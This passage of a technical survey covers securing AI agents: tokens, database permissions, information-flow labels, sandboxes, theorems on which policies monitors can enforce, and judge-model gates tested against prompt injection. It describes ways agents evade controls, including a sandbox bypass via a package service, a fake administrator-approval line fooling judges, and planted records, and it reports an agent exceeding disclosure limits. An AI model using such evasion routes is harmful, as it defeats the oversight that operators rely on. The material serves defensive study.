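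OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, replaces the permanent key with a token. An authorisation server issues the token after the user or company agrees. The token expires at a set time and lists its scopes, which are names for kinds of access, such as `files:read`. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth. The agent's software must state which tool server a token is for, and that server must reject tokens issued for any other. If the agent attempts something beyond its scopes, the server should return an error naming the missing ones. The software can then ask for a broader token, so an agent can start with very little access. However, the protocol makes authorisation support optional, and tools that run on the user's own machine and communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the local environment instead.

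Scopes are usually much coarser than the policy, like the general mail credential in Wei and Xiong's example. A scope called `refunds:write` would cover every order in the shop. Surapani and colleagues describe two published extensions that help. Rich Authorization Requests let a token carry structured details, which could include an order number and an amount. Token exchange lets a service obtain a new token that records who it is acting for. Both require the issuer and the receiving service to agree on what the fields mean, but no common vocabulary exists yet for the tasks people give to agents.

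A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. If the compiler in Hardy's story had required a capability for the output file instead of a name, it would not have overwritten the billing file, because the user had no capability for that file. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that requires capabilities at every step from the user to the tool.

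Macaroons are tokens that borrow part of the idea. Anyone holding one can add restrictions to it but cannot remove them. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key. The payment service holds a secret $k$ and issues a token with an identifier $\mathit{id}$ and a code $t_0$. Adding a restriction $c_i$ replaces the code:

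$$t_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(k,\mathit{id}),\qquad t_i=\mathrm{HMAC}(t_{i-1},c_i).$$

Suppose the shop's gateway adds the restrictions "order #W2890441", "at most $54.04" and "expires in five minutes", then gives the token to a sub-agent with only the final code, $t_3$. The sub-agent could add a fourth restriction but could not remove the third, because that would require $t_2$, which it cannot work out from $t_3$. The payment service recomputes the chain from $k$, compares the result with $t_3$ and checks each restriction against the request.

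This works only if the service can interpret the restrictions. A token also cannot enforce a shared total by itself, so the service needs a ledger when several sub-agents hold copies of it.

The receiving service should make its own authorisation check even when a gateway has already made one. The Agentic AI Foundation says the authorisation server establishes what the user granted, while the receiving server determines whether the token is valid there and whether local policy allows the call. The service's own check also covers requests that bypass the gateway. According to Surapani and colleagues, only a check at the service can guarantee the refusal of a call that bypasses the agent's own software.

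The shop can make that detour harder by keeping credentials away from the agent. If the agent could read a file containing the payment key, it could bypass the gateway and pay refunds directly. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes SUDP, a system in which a separate custodian holds the credentials. The user approves a standard description of one operation, and the custodian executes only the operation that matches it.

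### Rows, columns and queries

Databases have their own access controls, which apply whichever program sends the query. They can restrict an account to certain tables, to certain columns in a table and to certain rows. In PostgreSQL, a common open-source database, the shop could write:

```
GRANT SELECT (order_id, owner, status) ON orders TO refund_agent;
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
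CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (owner = current_setting('app.customer'));
```

The first line lets the agent's account read three columns, so it cannot read a home address stored in a fourth. The other lines attach a condition to every query the account makes. If the agent queries all orders while serving Mei, it gets only hers, and if it queries someone else's order, the database returns nothing.

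The rule depends on the value of `app.customer`, which should come from the login system. PostgreSQL lets any session change a custom setting like this one, so an agent that can write its own database commands could change it to a different customer. The shop can avoid this by letting only trusted code send commands, or by giving each customer a separate database account. By default, PostgreSQL also exempts administrators and the table's owner from row rules, so an agent that connects through the owner's account would bypass them without causing an error.

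A restricted view is a stored query that other programs can use like a table. The shop could define a view of delivered orders from the past 90 days, without card numbers, and give the agent access to the view but not to the underlying tables. Views can also show summaries, such as the number of returns per product, without showing the individual orders.

A parameterised query goes further by fixing the command in advance and leaving gaps only for values:

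```
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refunded'
WHERE order_id = $1 AND owner = $2;
```

The database analyses the command before it receives the values, so nothing written in an order number can add a second command or remove the ownership condition. This is the standard defence against SQL injection, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites it as a successful separation of instructions from data. The model supplies only `$1`, and trusted software fills in `$2` from the login session. If Mei owns several orders, the query cannot check whether the model chose the right one.

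The same technique can enforce the daily cap. Let `$1` now be the refund amount, and suppose a table holds one row for each day with the money reserved so far:

```
UPDATE daily_refunds SET reserved = reserved + $1
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE AND reserved + $1 <= 500;
```

If the day's total is $450, a request for $100 changes no row, and the software treats that as a refusal. If two requests arrive together, PostgreSQL in its default mode makes the second wait for the first, then tests the condition against the new total, so this one command is enough to make the atomic reservation the cap needs.

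The row only records the money, though. If another program can pay refunds without updating the table, the total will be wrong and the cap will fail. So the shop has to reserve the amount before it pays, and the payment service must accept requests only from the software that makes the reservation.

### Labels that follow the data

Row and column permissions control what data an agent can read, but not what it does with the data afterwards. An agent allowed to read Mei's address and send email could email the address to anyone. Information-flow labels deal with this by marking data and carrying the marks over to whatever the software makes from it.

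Trusted software first labels each item at its source. In the shop, Mei's order might get the label $\{\text{Mei}\}$ and an email from a supplier the label $\{\text{untrusted}\}$. When the software combines several items $x_1,\dots,x_n$ into a result $y$, it gives the result all of their marks. This is the joining rule:

$$L(y)=L(x_1)\cup\dots\cup L(x_n).$$

Finally, each destination $s$ has a set $A(s)$ of the marks it accepts, and the monitor allows $y$ to go there only if

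$$L(y)\subseteq A(s).$$

If the agent reads Mei's order and the supplier's email and then writes a message, the message has the label $\{\text{Mei},\text{untrusted}\}$. The shop may allow both marks in mail to Mei, so the monitor lets the message through to her. Mail to the supplier cannot carry the mark "Mei", so the monitor would block the same message if it were sent there. The payment-method argument of a refund accepts no untrusted data. If the supplier's email contains an attacker's gift-card number and the agent copies it into that argument, the monitor blocks the refund without having to recognise the email as an attack.

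Surapani and colleagues use an invented case to show how much the position of this check matters. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send salary information to an outside address. A monitor in the software that runs the agent can refuse, because the user asked only for calendar reading and the request came from an untrusted invitation. A check around the mail tool has only the outside address, so it cannot distinguish this message from one the user wanted. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and, without further information, must either refuse all outside mail or allow this message. But if a sub-agent contacts the mail service directly, the request never reaches the monitor in the agent's software.

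The joining rule is hard to apply to language models. An ordinary program computes a refund from particular variables, which a label tracker can follow, but a language model processes all the text in its context together. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the tracker can only assume that each output carries the labels of every input. Suppose the shop's agent reads complaints from ten customers to find a common fault. Everything it writes afterwards carries all ten names and the mark "untrusted". The agent can then no longer fill in a payment method or email any of the customers, since each may receive only their own data. When labels spread until the monitor allows almost nothing, the problem is called label explosion.

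One response is to keep data apart before a model combines it. The shop could start a fresh context for each customer or label web text by the site it came from. The research systems CaMeL and FIDES limit how untrusted content can influence the agent's actions. Another response is to permit exceptions. Declassification lets specified private data out, and endorsement lets specified untrusted data count as trusted for one purpose. For instance, a program could endorse the gift-card number if it matches a card on Mei's account. Each exception adds to the trusted base. A digital signature doesn't justify an exception by itself, because it proves who wrote a document but not that the contents are correct or safe.

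*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests measuring an input's influence by removing it and testing whether the agent's action changes. That could eventually replace the union with a smaller set of labels, but it is still a research problem. Surapani and colleagues propose a blunter rule: once an agent has read untrusted content, it needs fresh authorisation before it changes anything in that session. The rule is easy to enforce, but an agent that reads incoming mail all day would need fresh authorisation for nearly every change.

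### Commands and operating-system limits

Many agents, especially those that write software, can use a shell, a program that runs text commands. Checking each command against an allowlist of approved commands is a weak control, because a command's text does not determine what it will do. The effect also depends on the program the command names, that program's settings, the files it reads and the other programs it starts. For example, the command that runs a project's tests executes whatever code the tests contain, including code the agent has just written. A list of forbidden commands is never complete, because many different commands can have the same effect.

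Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, warns that a rule blocking a command "isn't a security boundary around the program" and that patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. The UT Austin lecture slides *Permissions and sandboxing* add that rules on tool calls do not govern the processes those calls start. Rules based on file names can also fail, because a name inside a permitted folder may be a link to a file elsewhere. Software should find the actual file before deciding whether to allow access.

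The operating system can restrict the resources themselves. Its core, the kernel, controls files and network connections, and an ordinary process can reach them only through requests known as system calls. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that a system call has a fixed form and documented effects. A program must make a system call to open a file, however the original command was worded.

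On Linux, a filter called seccomp can block chosen system calls, such as those a process uses to open network connections. The filter compares numbers and cannot read a file name stored in the process's memory, so it can prevent a process from opening files but cannot restrict the process to one folder. Bubblewrap, a Linux program for isolating processes, can add that restriction. It gives a process its own view of the file system, in which forbidden folders can be absent or read-only.

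Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes how Claude Code uses bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS to restrict the commands it runs. By default, commands can change files only in the current project folder and its subfolders, though they can read most of the computer. Every process that a command starts inherits these limits. Network traffic goes through a proxy, a separate program that checks the destination against a list of approved hosts. Anthropic argues that file and network limits are both necessary, because an agent without network limits could send out secret keys it had read, and one without file limits could alter the system to regain network access.

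These limits also have gaps. Claude Code's built-in file tools run outside the sandbox and follow separate rules, which Claude Code checks in its own process, according to a University of Vermont guide. The proxy decides by host name and does not decrypt traffic, so private data can still be sent to an approved website. An approved service can also relay requests. In an incident that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses, agents at OpenAI got around network restrictions through a service meant for downloading software packages. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code departs from default deny. It shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox, unless someone has changed the setting.

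A container isolates more of the system by giving a group of processes its own files, network and list of running processes. But it shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let a process escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware. An attacker who takes over that kernel must still break through the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, to reach the host. Virtual machines usually take longer to start and use more memory than containers. Anthropic says its shell sandbox is not sufficient for fully unattended work and suggests running it inside a container or virtual machine. Neither reduces what a credential permits. An agent that cannot escape its virtual machine could still refund every order in the shop if it had the payment key and could connect to the payment service.

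*AgentKernel* (2026) proposes combining a check on the tool call with limits in the kernel. Before a tool starts, the system examines the agent's identity, the source of its inputs and the tool's declared needs. From these it computes a list of permitted system calls, which the kernel enforces on the tool and every process the tool starts. A dishonest tool could not make calls outside its list, but it could still misuse the permitted ones. For example, if a refund tool needs to write to the payment connection, the kernel would let it write a refund for the wrong order.

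### Narrow operations and general shells

A refund tool has a few arguments with known meanings, and so the shop can write exact rules about them. A shell accepts any program, and no checker can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do. Bosque, a programming-language project, shows how much a narrow operation makes it possible to check. Its proposed payment operation takes an amount in dollars, a source account and a payee:

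```
api transfer(amt: USD, from: Account, payee: Account): Confirmation
```

The payment amount must be positive. It must be within a set limit unless the user has explicitly approved paying that amount to that payee. The operation also declares which account it uses.

With these conditions, a program can check a plan before any of it runs. In Bosque's example, a user asks an agent to pay Tom half of a lunch bill, and a model reads the amount from Tom's payment request. The request might contain a joke telling the agent to pay $1,000. The checker reports that the amount could exceed the limit and that the plan has no step asking for approval, and it can do this without detecting the joke. The design has been proposed but not deployed. In informal trials, Gemini 2.5 wrote correct code roughly 20% more often with this interface than with an equivalent one in TypeScript, which suggests that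 precise operations may also be easier for models to use.

Narrow operations are less flexible, because somebody has to foresee each one. If Mei wants her refund divided between a gift card and a bank card, a tool with a single payment-method argument cannot do it until a programmer adds the option and revises the rules. A coding agent needs even more freedom, since it may have to install a missing library or investigate a fault nobody anticipated. Surapani and colleagues observe that the value of agents lies in this flexibility, which tempts developers to give them broad tools and credentials from the start. Strict limits on a shell can also break common programs. Docker, which runs containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running it outside.

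A tool call can also look narrower than it is. `run_sql` and `execute_command`, for example, each take one typed argument, but that argument can contain almost any SQL statement or system command.

The shop can use different interfaces for different tasks. It could give the agent a sandboxed shell for analysing complaints, with no payment key and no route to the payment service, and provide refunds only through a narrow operation at the gateway. The agent could then write any analysis in the shell, and the refund rule would still apply to every payment. The table lists what each interface can contribute to such a design.

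| Interface | Facts visible | Rules decidable | What must be trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call at a gateway | Operation, arguments, login session and any facts the gateway looks up | Ownership, identity check, payment method, amount and daily cap | The gateway, its sources of facts, the tool's code and the controls that close other routes |
| Credential at the receiving service | The request and the token's scopes, restrictions and expiry | Whether the token covers the request; the service's own limits | The token's issuer, the secret keys and the service |
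| Database | Account, query, and old and new values | Access to rows and columns; ownership; totals | The database, its administrators and the source of the customer's identity |
| Labelled data | Marks on each value and its destination | Whether private or untrusted data may go there | The original labels, the tracking software and whoever grants exceptions |
| Command text | The words of the command | Whether the text matches an approved command | The program it names, with its settings, files and any programs it starts |
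| Operating system | Process, system call, file and network address | Which files, hosts and system calls a process may use | The kernel or hypervisor, the sandbox settings and every approved service |

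## Theorems on what a monitor can enforce

A monitor can't enforce every rule, wherever the shop puts it. For example, a gateway can stop a refund to a stranger, but it can't make the agent send a receipt afterwards. Since 2000, computer scientists have proved fairly exact results about which rules a monitor can enforce, first for ordinary programs and more recently for AI agents.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

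In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program step by step and halt it just before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and Anderson's reference monitors belong to this class. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties. In symbols, if the policy $P$ is the set of acceptable runs, every unacceptable run $x$ must have a finite opening part that no continuation $y$ can repair:

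$$x\notin P\;\Rightarrow\;\exists n\;\forall y:\; x_{\le n}\,y\notin P,$$

where $x_{\le n}$ is the first $n$ steps of $x$.

The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run by itself, which excludes rules that compare several runs. The monitor also cannot observe later steps. If the run so far is unacceptable, the monitor has to halt it, because the program might end there, even if later steps would have put things right. A run that has become unacceptable must therefore stay unacceptable however it continues. The monitor can reject a run only by halting it at some step, so every unacceptable run must become unacceptable after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

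It follows that several halting monitors on the same program together enforce all of their policies. The shop can therefore check ownership at the gateway and file access in the operating system without designing one large policy for both.

The converse of the theorem is false, because there are safety properties that no monitor can enforce. Suppose a rule requires that nobody waits more than 30 seconds for a file. A violation happens at a definite moment, when the thirty-first second begins, so the rule is a safety property. But halting the program can't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that a limit of 30 program steps would be enforceable, because a halted program takes no more steps.

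### Actions a monitor can observe but not prevent

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this exception into an exact theorem. They divide actions into those the monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. One example rule forbids any login for three time units after a failure. Another requires the system to deliver whatever a user requests within three time units. Both are safety properties. The monitor can enforce the login rule by counting ticks after a failure and blocking logins until enough time has passed. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because the fourth tick after an unmet request breaks the rule and the monitor cannot prevent a tick.

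Basin and colleagues prove that a policy is enforceable exactly when it meets three conditions:

- Every violation has a finite opening part that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an action the monitor can only observe.
- A program can always determine whether a finite history could still be part of an acceptable run.
- A run in which nothing has happened yet is acceptable.

Where a monitor runs can affect which rules it can enforce on an agent. For example, a monitor on the Anthropic servers that run web searches can enforce a rule against searching for customers' names, but a monitor in the developer's application can usually only record the violation.

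Software can sometimes check in advance whether a policy is enforceable. If the policy is a finite automaton, an algorithm can always decide this, although it may need exponential time in the worst case. If the policy is an automaton with an unlimited stack for memory, the question is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

### Monitors that delay and insert actions

A monitor can do more than halt a program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies "edit automata", which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. An edit automaton can hold back a series of actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then release them in order if the series turns out to be acceptable. Database transactions work similarly, in that either every change takes effect or none does.

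This lets edit automata enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite run satisfies such a property exactly when its history is acceptable at infinitely many points. Each time the history becomes acceptable, the automaton can release everything it has held back. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some others, such as a rule that every non-empty run must eventually include an audit.

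A monitor can delay an action before deciding whether to allow it only while the action can stay inside the monitored system. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Many of an agent's most consequential actions are like this. For example, a shop that needs a receipt number from the payment service has to make the payment first.

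### A gate before irreversible tool calls

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) develops the theory for agents whose actions cannot be undone. In this model, the agent proposes one action at a time. Before the action takes effect, a gate allows it, blocks it or substitutes another. The gate has access to the proposed action, the actions that have already taken effect, and the answers to a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a message contains personal data. The first part of the theory assumes these answers are always correct.

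A gate is sound if it never lets a violation through, whatever the sequence of proposals. It is transparent if it never alters or blocks anything in a sequence that complies with the policy. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent. Ray calls a gate effective if it meets both.

For a policy $P$, let $\mathrm{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite histories that could still be part of a compliant run. The main theorem is that a policy $P$ that at least one run can satisfy has an effective gate if and only if $P$ is a safety property and the gate's program can recognise the histories in $\mathrm{Good}(P)$. The programs Ray considers are automata with a fixed number of states, some registers that store data, and counters, which may include one for each recipient. If the gate can run any program, the second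 condition is that some program can always decide whether a history is in $\mathrm{Good}(P)$.

Half of the proof is a recipe for building the gate. If $h$ is the history so far and $a$ is the proposed action, the gate follows the rule

$$g(h,a)=\begin{cases}\text{allow}&\text{if } ha\in\mathrm{Good}(P),\\ \text{block}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The history then never leaves $\mathrm{Good}(P)$, so the gate is sound. Every opening part of a compliant run is in $\mathrm{Good}(P)$, so the gate is also transparent. A blocked action does not enter the history, which is why the monitor in the earlier refund example could refuse $100 and still allow $50.

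The other half shows that no effective gate exists for a policy that is not a safety property. Such a policy has a violating run whose every opening part could also be the start of a compliant run. If the agent proposes the violating run's actions one by one, the gate has the same information at each step as it would in some compliant run, so transparency requires it to allow the action. The gate therefore allows the whole violating run and is not sound. Ray shows that a gate cannot avoid this result by making random decisions or substituting actions.

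Ray's counterexample is the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", which has the same form as the shop's rule about receipts. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to decide before any confirmation exists. If it blocks the payment, it interferes with an agent that would have confirmed it. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, and the gate cannot take the money back.

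An edit automaton could enforce this rule by holding the payment until the agent issues the confirmation, provided that the payment can wait. Ray concludes that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. But the example depends on one confirmation covering all earlier payments. Suppose instead that each payment needs its own confirmation, and that the agent makes payments 1 and 2, confirms 1, makes payment 3, confirms 2, and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always awaiting confirmation, so the history is never acceptable after the first payment and the edit automaton never releases anything. Ligatti and colleagues use a similar sequence, in which a program opens and closes files or other resources, to show the limits of their own monitors.

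A designer can often replace such a rule with a nearby safety property. In Schneider's example, a seller who has received a payment may do nothing except provide the service. The shop could likewise block every other action after a refund until the agent sends the receipt. The agent could still stop without sending it, but could not move on to another customer. If the receipt does not depend on the refund, the shop could also require the agent to send it first, and a gate can enforce that order exactly.

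Ray applies the theory to an assistant that sends emails and makes payments under three policies.

| Policy | What the gate needs | Can the gate enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|---|
| Never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list | The list, and a judgement about the email's contents | Only if the judgement is always correct |
| Never transfer more than a cap $c$ to any one recipient in a day | A running total for each recipient and day, and a trusted clock | Yes |
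| Send nothing after the user revokes access | A record of whether the user has revoked access | Yes |

The cap works like the shop's refund cap, except that each recipient has a separate total. A new counter starts each day, so the gate never has to reset an old one. But if the agent could choose the date, it could give itself a fresh allowance at any time.

The revocation policy fits Basin and colleagues' distinction between actions a monitor can only observe and actions it can prevent. The gate cannot stop the user from revoking access, but it can block every email that follows. Sankar and colleagues' monitor for the online shop also stays within the limits of what a monitor can enforce, because its temporal rules refer only to the past.

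### Predicting what a policy will allow

Checking one action against a policy can be easy even when nobody can work out what the policy as a whole will do. For example, Ray proves that whether a policy can ever block anything is undecidable for policies that can use two unlimited counters, each of which can go up, go down and be tested for zero.

The proof uses the Minsky machine, a simple model of a computer whose only memory is two such counters. It can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether it will halt. For any such machine, Ray constructs a policy that carries out one of the machine's instructions each time the agent performs an action called "tick", and forbids the tick at which the machine would halt. The policy can therefore block something if and only if the machine halts, so an algorithm that answered the author's question would also solve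 the halting problem. The gate can still enforce the policy easily, because it carries out only one instruction per tick.

Caps and revocation avoid the problem because they need much less. Revocation takes a single yes-or-no record. In a spending cap, the counters only go up, the gate compares each one only with a fixed number, and one recipient's counter has no effect on another's. Suppose the cap is $500 per recipient and payments are in whole dollars. A total above $500 can never fall back, so the analysis can treat all such totals as the same. That leaves 502 cases, 0 to 500 and "over". If a run breaks the cap for one recipient, the payments to that recipient alone would also break it, so the analysis can follow a single recipient even if the gate will deal with thousands.

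Ray shows that an algorithm can always determine whether a policy of this kind can block anything. The problem is in PSPACE, meaning that the memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the policy, although the time may grow exponentially. Ray's class of policies also includes rate limits and rules that require a login before access.

Fairly ordinary rules fall outside this class. "Total refunds may not exceed total sales" compares two rising counters. The difference between them can go up and down, and Ray notes that such comparisons can bring back the full power of the Minsky machine. The reservation system that Wei and Xiong proposed for the refund cap also falls outside, because the total goes down when a payment fails and the shop releases the money. That alone doesn't make it undecidable, since a total that must stay between $0 and $500 has a finite number of values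 and software could search them all.

A similar problem arises when agents can pass on their permissions. The shop might want to know whether a sub-agent that summarises complaints could ever obtain the right to pay refunds. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each file or other object. Each cell lists the user's or program's rights over the object. Commands check for certain rights, then add or delete rights, or create or remove rows and columns. In one example, Sam creates a file called Data, becomes its owner and gives Joe the right to read it.

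A right leaks when a command adds it to a cell that did not have it. Sharing a file with a colleague is therefore also a leak, so asking whether a right can leak is useful only after setting aside the people and programs the owner trusts. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine, for every set of commands and every starting table, whether a given right can leak. Their proof encodes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, in the table. Each row represents one square of the machine's tape, and rights represent the symbols on the tape and the machine's current state. The commands simulate the machine's moves, so a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state.

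In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in other parts of the 1976 paper, but the main result stands. They also proved that result for the narrower question the shop would ask, which is whether a particular user or program can obtain a particular right over a particular object.

Individual cases can still be easy. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, Alice owns a file, and the only command that grants the right to read a file requires whoever runs it to have that right already. Nobody has the right at the start, so nobody can ever get it. Harrison and colleagues warned against reading too much into their theorem, which means only that designers have to look at restricted classes of systems or at one system at a time.

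If no command can create new rows or columns, the question becomes decidable, though it is PSPACE-complete and so probably takes exponential time in the worst case. This matters for software in which agents create sub-agents and choose their rights, because creation makes the general question undecidable. An organisation that fixes its list of sub-agents and their rights in advance does not need a general algorithm, because it can read the list.

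### Conditions that need a judge

The policy on personal data depends on a semantic predicate, so the gate needs a judge, which in several current products is another model. In Ray's theory, the judge scores how likely each proposed action is to break the rule, and the gate blocks any action whose score reaches a threshold. A violation that the gate allows is a miss, and a compliant action that it blocks is a false block. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks.

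Any fixed body of information limits how well a rule can trade off missed violations against false blocks. Let $\mathrm{roc}(\beta)$ be the lowest false-block rate that any rule can achieve with a miss rate of at most $\beta$. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to identify the best rule, which blocks an action when the evidence is sufficiently more likely to come from a violation than from a compliant action. No combination of judges can do better with the same information. Extra information, such as who wrote an instruction, can improve the best trade-off, but a particular judge may not use it well.

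When violations are rare, most blocks can be mistaken even if error rates are low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 10,000 calls, of which 10 are violations. A gate that misses 10% of the violations and blocks 5% of the compliant calls would block 9 violations and about 500 compliant calls.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Compliant calls | about 500 | about 9,490 | 9,990 |

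The gate stops nine of the ten violations, but fewer than 2% of the calls it blocks are violations. A person who reviews every blocked call will see about 55 harmless ones for each violation and may start approving calls without checking them. The false-block rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the blocks to be correct.

Misses also add up over repeated attempts. If an agent attempts $H$ violations and the gate misses each one independently with probability $\beta$, the chance that at least one gets through is

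$$1-(1-\beta)^H.$$

With a 10% miss rate and ten attempts, this is about 65%.

Ray also describes a certificate that limits misses without any assumption about how the judge's scores are distributed. Someone collects $n$ known violations, has the judge score them and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. To keep the chance of a missed violation in a run of $H$ actions at or below $\delta$, the gate sets its threshold at the $k$-th lowest score, where

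$$k=\left\lfloor\frac{(n+1)\,\delta}{H}\right\rfloor.$$

The guarantee holds on average over samples and runs, provided the violations in the sample are statistically interchangeable with those that reach the gate in use. It puts no limit on false blocks.

With too few examples, $k$ is zero and the gate must block every action. The certificate then holds trivially, because a gate that blocks everything cannot miss a violation. A 5% target for a single action requires at least 19 known violations, and the same target for a run of 20 actions requires 399. Ray gives another version that uses whole runs as examples and avoids the factor of $H$, but the sampled runs must then resemble future runs.

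An attacker can break the assumption behind the certificate by writing text that makes a violation look harmless to the judge. If the attacker can raise the miss rate by at most $\bar\eta$ at each step, the upper bound on the chance of an unsafe run rises from $\delta$ to $\delta+H\bar\eta$. The gate could compensate with a stricter target, but only if someone can establish an upper bound on $\bar\eta$. Testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound, because an untested attack might work better. The cap and the revocation rule do not have this weakness, because the gate checks them without using the judge.

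### Ray's tests of judges

Ray tested 23 judge models on 132 instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. Of these, 97 were ordinary user tasks and 35 were attackers' goals. The chance that a judge gave a randomly chosen attacker's goal a higher score than a randomly chosen user task ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing would give 50%. Larger models were not consistently better.

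When Ray set the certificate's target miss rate at 5%, all 23 judges had to block everything, because calibration used half of the 35 violations, which was too few for that target. At a target of 10%, Google's Gemma-2-9B missed only about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of legitimate tasks. At 20%, its measured miss rate was about 14%, but the statistical upper limit was 26%, so the data could not confirm that it met the target.

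The test was hard because the judges saw only the text of each instruction, not whether it came from the user or from a document the agent had read. Some attackers' goals look harmless without that information. Knowing the source helps, but only if the judge can use it. In another experiment, Ray made 123 pairs with the same action and the same text, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version a higher score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

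Results also varied with the test data. On a separate set of 60 hand-labelled tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to a 10% target missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of compliant calls. A company would therefore need to test a judge on its own agent's actions before relying on it.

To test the judges under attack, Ray added a short claim of administrator approval to the text of all 35 violations and kept the threshold fixed. For 8 of the 11 judges tested, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B's miss rate rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed fewer violations with the added text, though the difference could be due to chance. Newer models may resist this trick, but a fixed phrase is a much weaker attack than one an adversary has tuned against the judge.

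Tests of single actions can't show how an agent reacts when the gate refuses an action. One agent might give up after a refusal, while another tries a different violation. The two would look identical in any test without a gate so, as Ray proves, such tests are not enough to predict how well a gate will perform in use, even when combined with the judge's error rates. One can calculate the gate's best strategy if the agent's reactions are fully known, but a real agent's reactions usually are not.

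Ray therefore also ran an agent based on a 7-billion-parameter model through 949 attacked tasks, with and without a gate. Without the gate, 45 attacks succeeded. With a gate that used a 3-billion-parameter judge, 4 succeeded, but the gate blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A larger judge with a higher threshold blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

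In a paired rerun of 389 tasks, the gate with the smaller judge prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it. Another 5 attacks succeeded only with the gate present, because a refusal had led the agent to take different actions. The harm from false blocks was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the same gate reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

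## When every step is permitted but the result is not

A user asks a scheduling assistant to find a time for a team meeting. The policy allows the assistant to tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. The assistant reads the calendar and offers a colleague one free slot. The policy permits both actions, and even a monitor that never misjudges an action would allow them.

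The assistant could still break the policy in two ways. It might already have sent so many other slots that its messages together disclose more than the user agreed to. Or it might have picked this slot because one of the busy periods is a confidential interview. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studies both problems. It uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for any case in which each action passes its own check but the result breaks the overall policy. A monitor that keeps a record of the run can catch the first failure but not the second, because no single run contains the evidence for it.

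### Failures within one run

Pandey and colleagues tested the first problem on a live agent. They gave Qwen3-30B a calendar task 60 times, with a limit on total disclosure. In 22 runs, the agent exceeded the limit through disclosures that were each permitted. With a guard that compared each action with the user's stated purpose, the agent still failed in 20 of 60 runs. Another guard tracked everything the agent had disclosed and refused any action that would exceed the limit. With that guard, the agent never failed in 60 runs, and the guard blocked nothing in 120 runs of harmless tasks. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

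The successful guard works like the refund cap. Other rules of this kind depend on the order of actions, such as the ban on writing to the network after reading a file in *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009).

Memory helps only if the record contains the relevant facts. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, replayed recorded runs through a temporal-logic monitor with five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action. The monitor flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks built from calls that look harmless one by one, and 70.1% of the successful attacks in AgentDojo. It also flagged 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs, and 79.2% of those in the banking tasks. The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, so the monitor flagged every risky action, and a list of forbidden words would have performed as well.

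An attacker may also be able to write to the record. Kekatos and colleagues tested a simple check on where a payee's details came from. One planted line defeated the check in 94% to 99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying the details to the particular lookup that produced them stopped this attack. In an example from *VIGIL* (2026), an agent ran a script that made an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The monitor missed the violation because both steps happened inside the script and left no trace.

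### Failures that no single run contains

Suppose the assistant stays within every limit on quantity. If a busy slot on the calendar is an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers the colleague slot 10. If the same busy slot is a confidential interview, it offers slot 11. The request and the free times are identical in both cases, and both offers are true. But the offer depends on why the slot is busy, so a colleague who knows the assistant's habits could learn something about the reason.

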